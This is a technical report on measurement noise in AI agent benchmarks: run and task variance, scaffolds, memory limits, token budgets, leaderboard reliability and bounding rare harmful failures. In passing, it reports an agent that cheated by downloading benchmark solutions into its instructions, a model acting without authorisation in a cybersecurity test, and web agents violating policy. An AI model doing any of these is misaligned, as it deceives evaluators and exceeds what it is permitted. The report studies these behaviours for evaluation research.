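Repeated runs help much more when the agents attempt the same tasks. Pairing their results by task removes most of the task variance, so most of what remains is run variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point and reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller when the noise from sampling answers is larger than the noise from sampling questions.

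In this example, detecting a 2-point gain on new tasks would take about 1,380 tasks with nine runs each, or about 890 with unlimited runs, so no number of runs on 500 tasks would be enough. If the second agent is only a slightly changed version of the first, c may be close to 1, which would make V_diff close to zero. Nine runs on each of the 500 tasks would then be nearly enough to support the claim about new tasks too.

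In his own example, Miller calculated that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between models with no run variance, and he advised that new tests should have at least 1,000. But he used a V_diff of 1/9 where his assumptions imply 1/12, so the correct number is 727. None of the four agent benchmarks described at the start of this report has even that many tasks.

With one run per task, a tester can also use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It looks only at the tasks on which the agents disagree. Suppose agent A solves 70 tasks that B fails, and B solves 50 that A fails. The test statistic is

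(|70 − 50| − 1)² / (70 + 50) = 3.0

This is below 3.84, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, so A's four-point lead on 500 tasks could be luck.

### Groups of related tasks

If the shop's 500 requests are really ten situations in fifty wordings each, they contain much less information than 500 unrelated requests. An agent that misunderstands the 30-day rule may fail all fifty wordings of one situation. For groups of m tasks, grouping multiplies the variance of the score by approximately

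1 + (m − 1) ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same group. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. If ρ is 0, grouping doesn't matter, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single task.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of question templates affects the variability of scores on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics question, all generated from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between samples of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

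Tasks from one code repository vary much more than tasks from one template. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. But agent benchmarks can also use templates. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 network configuration tasks, made from 96 templates with five versions each. If these versions were as similar as those in GSM-Symbolic, where ρ was 0.74, the 480 tasks would be about as informative as 121 independent ones. None of the work cited here measured ρ for these templates, so the true figure could be much higher.

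The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. Miller found that it could be three times the ordinary standard error on reading tests where several questions share a passage. But it is unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole repositories from tests with only two, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time. Taking ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark worked far better. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the effect of grouping to within 3% for a typical new agent, as long as the test used at least two repositories. However, the effect varied considerably between agents.

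Such errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing from the same year, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Small tests

Most of the calculations above assume that the score is normally distributed. This works well for hundreds of tasks but can fail badly for twenty. If an agent solves 19 of 20 tasks, the normal formula gives a 95% interval from 85% to 105%, and the upper end is impossible. The lower end is also too high, because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, and a lucky score near 100% makes the standard error too small. If all 20 runs succeed, the interval has no width, which is a problem especially when failures are rare.

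The Wilson interval avoids these problems. For an observed success rate p̂ on N tasks, its ends are

[ p̂ + z² / 2N ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / N + z² / 4N² ) ] / (1 + z² / N)

With z = 1.96 and 19 successes in 20, it extends from 76% to 99%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such methods on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors and the normal formula for paired comparisons also failed on small tests. For a single agent, the researchers recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which combines the results with a prior assumption about how likely each success rate is. For grouped or paired tasks, they recommend Bayesian methods.

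Their main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods by drawing the true success rates from the distribution those methods assumed. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal formula. A Wilson interval is simpler to defend when each task has one run, but it isn't suitable for pooled repeated runs because it treats every result as independent.

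Keller and colleagues instead fit generalized linear mixed models to all the results at once. These models can separate the sources of variance and estimate how difficult each task is, but they require an additional assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, which is hard to check on a small test.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) next to an agent's accuracy. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

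ICC = V_task / (V_task + V_run)

It also equals the correlation between two runs of the same task. For DeepSWE-preview in the example above, it is 0.1132 / 0.2257, or 0.50.

The researchers gave two OpenAI models web search and ran each 64 times on every question in GAIA's validation set. GAIA has three difficulty levels, and the third is the hardest.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
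|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model configurations. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy and the lowest ICC.

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher ICC as greater consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 is both more reliable and more capable than GPT-4o on GAIA. Their own figures don't quite support the claim about reliability for Level 3. The reported ICCs and task variances imply a V_run of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because its success probabilities also differed little between questions. Similarly, an agent that solves every task with a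 probability of 99% has an ICC of zero, although it hardly ever fails. The ICC is useful for planning a test, but V_run is a better measure of how much an agent's results vary from run to run.

The estimated ICC fell as the number of runs grew. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.43 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Much of the fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as V_task. That variance also includes run variance, equal to V_run / r, so the formula overstates V_task, especially with few runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract V_run / r. On their programming problems, two or three runs of half the problems were enough to estimate the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

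*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* applies the same measure to a different comparison. Its runs fall into groups called cells within each task, and the ICC is the share of variance that reflects real differences between cells. The reliability of an average over n runs is then

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a single-run reliability of 0.39 to 0.46 for three tasks combined, depending on the method of analysis. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take seven runs per cell if single-run reliability is 0.39, or five if it is 0.46.

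### Unstable tasks and stable rankings

A ranking of agents can stay the same even when their results on single tasks vary widely. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 32 scientific programs to make faster. An agent works on each program for up to eight hours, and its score is the share of the running time it saves, provided the results are still correct. In version 1.0, eight agents attempted every task three times. An agent's result on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its total score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs.

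Averaging explains most of the difference. If results on 32 tasks vary independently by 10 points each, their mean varies by 10 / √32, or about 1.8 points. The same two agents came first and second in all three rounds, and the same agent came last. The others changed places only with close competitors.

The ranking was stable because the strongest agent scored about three times as much as the weakest. Agents with similar scores are harder to separate. In version 1.1, sixteen agents each attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% and Tencent's Hy4-Preview 45.2%, a gap smaller than either agent's standard deviation across repeated runs (2.5 and 4.4 points, respectively). Liu and colleagues also recalculated the differences between agents on thousands of random resamples of the 32 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the agents below them, but no other adjacent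 agents in the ranking were clearly different. Across all 120 pairs of agents, 64 pairs were clearly different. The resulting intervals account only for the choice of tasks, so including variance between runs would make them wider.

The measurement itself caused some of the variation. When the researchers retested finished programs without rerunning the agents, the total score still had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Some programs' speeds varied slightly between tests, and ten of the 173 programs passed the correctness check in one test but failed it in another.

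A language-model grader can have a similar effect. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images, reports standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points when two agents were completely rerun, and 0.8 and 0.95 points when only the grading was repeated. Each figure comes from three repetitions, which is too few to show how much of the variation in the reruns came from grading. The ranking of the two agents did not change.

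### Choosing between more tasks and more runs

If the tasks already exist and the aim is to estimate performance on new ones, the best use of a limited number of runs is to attempt as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 runs when V_task is five times V_run. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each, and running 400 tasks once each would lower it further. Repeating tasks becomes more useful once the tester has used every available task, or when new tasks are expensive to write and check.

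Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for the second case. If a new task costs c_task and a run costs c_run, it is

r = √( (V_run / V_task) × (c_task / c_run) )

For an agent like DeepSWE-preview, V_run and V_task are nearly equal. If a task costs $100 to create and a run costs $4, the ideal is five runs per task. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, V_run was only 0.28 times V_task, so the ideal at the same prices would be two or three runs. Missing the ideal number slightly does little harm. Using five runs when 1.6 would have been ideal widened Zhou and colleagues' intervals by only 9%.

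A paired comparison justifies more runs per task because it has less task variance. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the same prices would justify about eight runs of each agent per task. Even a tester who plans to run most tasks once should repeat some of them, since a single run of each task can't show how much of the variance comes from differences between runs.

Repeated runs can take a lot of compute. With two agents and 500 tasks, the nine runs per agent needed to detect a 2-point gain come to 9,000 attempts, and the 36 needed for a 1-point gain come to 36,000. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for the 40,000 attempts they ran on their own machines. At that rate, the 2-point comparison would take almost 800 GPU hours and the 1-point comparison more than 3,000. The researchers acknowledge that repeated runs are a serious burden for academic groups.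 A developer who would adopt the new version only for a 5-point gain can avoid most of this computation, because two runs of each agent are enough at s = 1.5.

### Stopping early

Testers can also save money by stopping when the answer is clear. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) simulated this with published results, revealing the outcomes for pairs of agents in random order and checking how soon a partial test reached the same conclusion as the complete one. A share of the tasks counted as enough if at most 5% of the conclusions in each direction were wrong, the tasks covered all the important groups, and at most a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided.

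| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to tell which agent scores higher |
|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% |

AppWorld tests agents that operate everyday apps, and SWE-bench Lite is a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems. On SWE-bench Lite, early conclusions were usually right, but too many comparisons remained undecided. Finding out whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points took less evaluation than finding out whether it led at all, because a lead of a single task no longer decided the answer.

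Huang checks conclusions against the result of the completed benchmark, which is itself uncertain. Reaching the same conclusion with 15% of the tasks doesn't establish that it would hold on new tasks or in another run. Running the cheapest tasks first can also mislead, because the agents may hardly differ on them.

A tester who checks for a significant difference after every batch and stops as soon as one appears will also raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good agents will appear different about 14% of the time. Sequential tests prevent this by setting stricter thresholds for the early checks. The shop could plan to check after 100, 250 and 500 requests and stop early only if one agent has a large lead.

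## How the scaffold, hardware and budget change the score

Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same tasks because they used different scaffolds, machines or token limits. More runs won't remove this difference, since it isn't random.

In the loop Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ, the model generates each output Gₖ. The scaffold writes the first context, determines which old messages stay in later contexts, and defines the tools the model can call. The machine affects the responses Rₖ, for example when a program runs out of memory and the model receives an error instead of a result. The budget, in tokens, calls or minutes, limits the number of steps.

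Suppose the shop limits its agent to four calls. The successful run from Dana's example would issue the refund on its last allowed call. An agent that first opened last year's order and then corrected itself would need one more call, so it would fail. The limit would lower the scores of agents that make this mistake and repair it, but wouldn't affect agents that never make it.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

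Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) starts from a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the company's computer cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees a container and the memory use at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specifies, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a provider that tolerated such spikes.

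Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts (1x) to no cap.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly rose, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use solutions that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy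 test suites.

One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some LLMs start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, which works when the memory limit is generous. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other LLMs implement the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects the LLMs' ranking as well as their scores.

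The change near 3x is probably less sharp than it sounds. With a p-value of 0.40, the test could not distinguish the 2-point gain from noise, but the gain may still be real. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Scores on 227 problems, each run ten times, were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. If the results varied as much between runs as DeepSWE-preview's did, that difference would have a standard error of about 1 point, so it could be chance, though a stronger model would probably vary less. Anthropic also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but has not measured this formally.

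### Setting limits that rarely matter

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the upper limit of hardware resources for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to prevent accidental crashes but small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. An upper limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until test configurations match.

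For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with large reserves of time, processor power and memory, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes exceeded the time limit or its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting for longer output that might have helped.

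Generous resource limits make scores easier to reproduce, but they also hide differences in how efficiently agents use resources. A company that runs agents on small machines may learn more from a test with tight limits.

### One model in nine scaffolds

Gorinova and colleagues collected the nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 to show how much a score can depend on the scaffold.

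| Scaffold | Score with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% ± 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3% ± 2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% ± 2.6 |
| TongAgents | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Droid | 69.9% ± 2.5 |
| Crux | 66.9% |
| Mux | 66.5% ± 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% ± 2.9 |

The range of almost 22 points is as large as the difference between some generations of models. But these are submissions from different teams, not a controlled experiment, and both ends of the range are doubtful. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded a solution from the internet in several cases and written it into its own instructions. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to 0, so 79.8% may be too high.

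Faulty tasks in the benchmark partly explain Claude Code's 58.0% score. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that this pair gained 12.1 points when version 2.1 repaired them, which would bring it to about 70%. Some of the repaired tasks had not allowed valid solutions enough resources to finish, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

Version 2.1 also provides a better comparison, because a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran and checked every entry. The table compares each developer's own scaffold with Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own.

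| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Most of these gaps are far smaller than 22 points but still large enough to affect a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about four points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in Google's scaffold and about four points lower in Terminus 2. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so this reversal may be due to chance.

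Companies' own reports add more variation. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, while Anthropic measured about 81% for the same model using a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Including the two leaderboard entries, the model has four scores on this benchmark, spread over ten points.

### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

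Experiments that vary only the scaffold have found anything from almost no effect to a very large one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 28 points, for a Claude Opus model on GAIA's second level. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds at the harder level, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

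Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), *τ-bench* scores moved by up to 27 points when only the scaffold changed, but each score came from 15 tasks, so the largest gap was a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran one combination without changing anything, its score rose by 13 points.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared these two specialised scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones and found that neither product had a clear advantage in time horizon tests. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suggests that the products suit people who check in on the agent's work, whereas its tests are fully automated. For example,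 GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

In the most thorough recent comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired software tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

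| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The two stronger models solved nearly every task in any scaffold, so their results had little room to vary. Inkling's results varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds. Token use could vary much more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

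A scaffold can also change how a model solves a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how agents reproduced scientific results on CORE-Bench. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. A scaffold that leads models to read numbers off charts may hurt a model with poor vision but hardly affect one with better vision. Adding a fixed number of points therefore cannot convert scores from one scaffold to another.

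### Token budgets and reasoning effort

A low score can mean that the agent couldn't solve the tasks or that it ran out of tokens first. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models with much larger token budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). When the context became too long, the scaffold replaced old messages with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget (or the top of its usual range) to the extended one.

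| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench partly reflects a small increase in the budget, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models tested on FrontierMath stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, so a test with a small budget could miss part of the progress from one generation to the next. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of score against tokens used, instead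 of a score at a single budget.

The scoring behind these curves is more lenient than in ordinary use. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and one correct answer counted even if the agent later replaced it. In half of the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was right. The resulting scores are closer to pass@k than to pass@1. Counting only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered most scores but did not change the conclusions about larger budgets.

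More tokens don't always help, even on long tasks. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, its time horizon barely changed. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens, and some agents did substantially better once the researchers stopped enforcing it. But 39 of the 60 original runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent mistook a job with millions of items for one with 49 and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

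Very tight limits can save tokens but make an agent less accurate. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), enforcing a cap cut the tokens per solved coding task from 13,720 to 1,179 and lowered the success rate by 20 points. Telling the agent about the cap made no more difference than adding a sentence with no budget information. The researchers tried only one such sentence, so its wording may have affected the result.

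Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before each output. On 161 tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising it from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 by 23.6 points, with nearly all of the gain between medium and high. GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points across the three settings. It led Gemini at every setting, by 25.5 points at low but only about 4 at high.

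### Ranking systems and ranking models

A company buying a finished agent needs a ranking of systems, meaning models in particular scaffolds. If it plans to put a model into its own scaffold, it needs a ranking of models that holds in scaffolds nobody has tested yet. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how well current leaderboards support each ranking.

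They used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. Suppose several teachers mark pupils' essays on several topics. A teacher who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the ranking of the pupils, but a teacher who prefers a certain style does. Having that teacher mark more essays won't correct the ranking, so the school needs more teachers. In agent evaluation, the models correspond to the pupils, the tasks to the topics and the scaffolds to the teachers.

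The theory divides the variation in results among these sources and their combinations. Variation that matters for the intended conclusion is signal, and variation that could change the ranking by accident is noise:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For a ranking of models based on t tasks and s scaffolds, the formula is

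R_model = V_M / (V_M + V_TM / t + V_SM / s + V_rest / (t × s))

V_M is the variance of lasting differences between models. V_TM measures how far models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_SM how far they differ in which scaffolds suit them. V_rest contains everything else, including variation between runs. With unlimited tasks, two of the noise terms disappear, but the scaffold term remains:

R_model = V_M / (V_M + V_SM / s)

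For a ranking of systems, differences due to scaffolds count as signal:

R_system = (V_M + V_S + V_SM) / (V_M + V_S + V_SM + (V_TM + V_TS + V_rest) / t)

Here V_S is the variance between scaffolds, and V_TS measures how far scaffolds differ in which tasks suit them.

For example, suppose V_M, V_SM, V_TM and V_TS are all 1, V_S is 0.5 and V_rest is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.96 for systems and 0.64 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.67, while adding two more scaffolds would raise it to 0.78.

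Hardy and colleagues applied this to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project at Princeton University. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model.

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
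| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.7. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds on the order of the same models ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

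Combining benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability for models rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running every task costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

The figures for models are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577. The analysis uses log-odds instead of percentages, so the results apply only approximately to published scores.

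A different set of models and scaffolds can give a much better result. The experiment by Dan and colleagues attributes 2.65% of the variance in single results to the model, 0.36% to the match between model and scaffold, and 65% to what remains after accounting for tasks and scaffolds. Putting these shares into the formula, with 642 tasks and one scaffold, gives

2.65 / (2.65 + 0.36 + 65 / 642) = 0.85

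This is only a rough estimate, since it rests on three models, one of them clearly weaker than the others.

### Are leaderboards mostly noise?

Leaderboards mostly reflect real differences between the systems they test, with reliabilities of at least 0.935, even though memory can change a score by 6 points and a scaffold can change it by 20. Faulty tasks don't necessarily change the order either, as Buchanan and colleagues found when they repaired Terminal-Bench. The same leaderboards are much less reliable for ranking the underlying models. On GAIA, the reliability for models is 0.318, which means a correlation of only about 0.56 with the ranking scores the researchers want to estimate.

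Reliability for systems is high partly because the leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong ones, so two systems with neighbouring ranks may still be too close to tell apart. Hardy and colleagues also found that the scores are much less reliable than the rankings, so a rule such as "deploy only above 80%" needs more evidence than a choice between two systems.

### What a report has to disclose

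A reader can interpret a whole-task score only if the report describes the complete test:

- the exact model version and its reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its version, including the instructions, the tools and the way it shortens old messages
- the guaranteed memory and processor power, the limits at which the software stops a run, and access to the internet
- the budget in tokens, calls and time, the number of answers allowed, any feedback, and how the grader treats a run that reaches a limit
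- the benchmark version, any tasks left out, the number of runs, and whether crashes count as failures or lead to a new attempt

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page states that its evaluation uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch AI's machines. The agent has no internet access, and the environment contains no project history from after the bug report. The agent can use up to 2 million new tokens and 20 million that the server has already processed. If it exceeds either limit, the grader tests the code as it stands.

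Evaluators may be unable to report some information. Epoch AI notes on its Terminal-Bench page that certain scaffolds set or change a model's reasoning effort in ways evaluators can't see or correct. Gorinova and colleagues would also require each submission to include a comparison that changes something other than the model, which would give readers at least a rough idea of how much the score depends on the setup.

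Version numbers can show which old results are still comparable. In the system that Terminal-Bench introduced with version 4.0, testers must run the agents again when the first number changes, for example because a task has more memory. They only need to regrade the old runs when the second number changes, and they can keep the old scores when the third changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It then ran the most important models again, found that their scores had risen significantly, and removed the older results from its default chart.

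## Rare harmful actions that average scores miss

An action that occurs once in 10,000 runs barely changes an agent's average score, even if it does more harm than all the agent's other failures combined. Differences in memory limits or scaffolds can shift the same score by several points.

Suppose two agents each handle 99% of the shop's refund requests correctly. When the first agent fails, it wrongly declines a refund, and an employee fixes the mistake at a cost of $10. The second usually fails in the same way, but once in 10,000 runs it sends refunds to hundreds of customers who didn't request them, which costs the shop $50,000. Failures therefore cost an average of $0.10 per run with the first agent and about $5.10 with the second. A test on 500 requests has only about a 5% chance of including the expensive failure. If included, that failure would lower the score by 0.2 percentage points,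 the same as one wrongly declined refund.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives an example from coding, where a minor syntax error and the deletion of a whole Git branch each count as one failed task. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Levy and colleagues, in which nearly 40% of web agents' successful tasks involved policy violations. Grading severity separately helps only with failures that happen during the test.

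### The rule of three

If an agent causes a severe failure with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Even after a clean test, the shop could therefore see up to 10,000 severe failures in a million requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

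| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At $0.20 per run, the last row would cost $600,000. A single failure raises the upper bound because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so one failure in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.6%.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. With n runs and a failure rate of p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1 / √(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating such rates, gives the same number and calls it infeasible for conversations of several turns.

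### Dependent runs, changed conditions and missed failures

The rule of three assumes independent runs. If the shop's 300 runs are 30 requests repeated ten times each, and the agent always treats the same request in the same way, there are only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10%. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs and the bound is about 5.5%.

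Correlated mistakes also weaken safeguards. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the shop has a second copy of its model approve every refund, and each copy misses 1% of invalid requests. If their mistakes were independent, 1 invalid request in 10,000 would get through, but if both copies miss the same requests, 1 in 100 will.

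The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose 0.1% of requests include a pasted email thread that contains someone else's order number, and the agent refunds the wrong person in half of these cases. That makes 500 wrong refunds in a million requests. If the test set has no such threads, the tester will never see this error, however many times they repeat the test.

Test conditions can also make a failure more common than it is in ordinary use. Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs in the UK AISI cybersecurity test, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. But the model had internet access and, according to Anthropic, ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the company's general-release models. The interval applies to tests of that kind and is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

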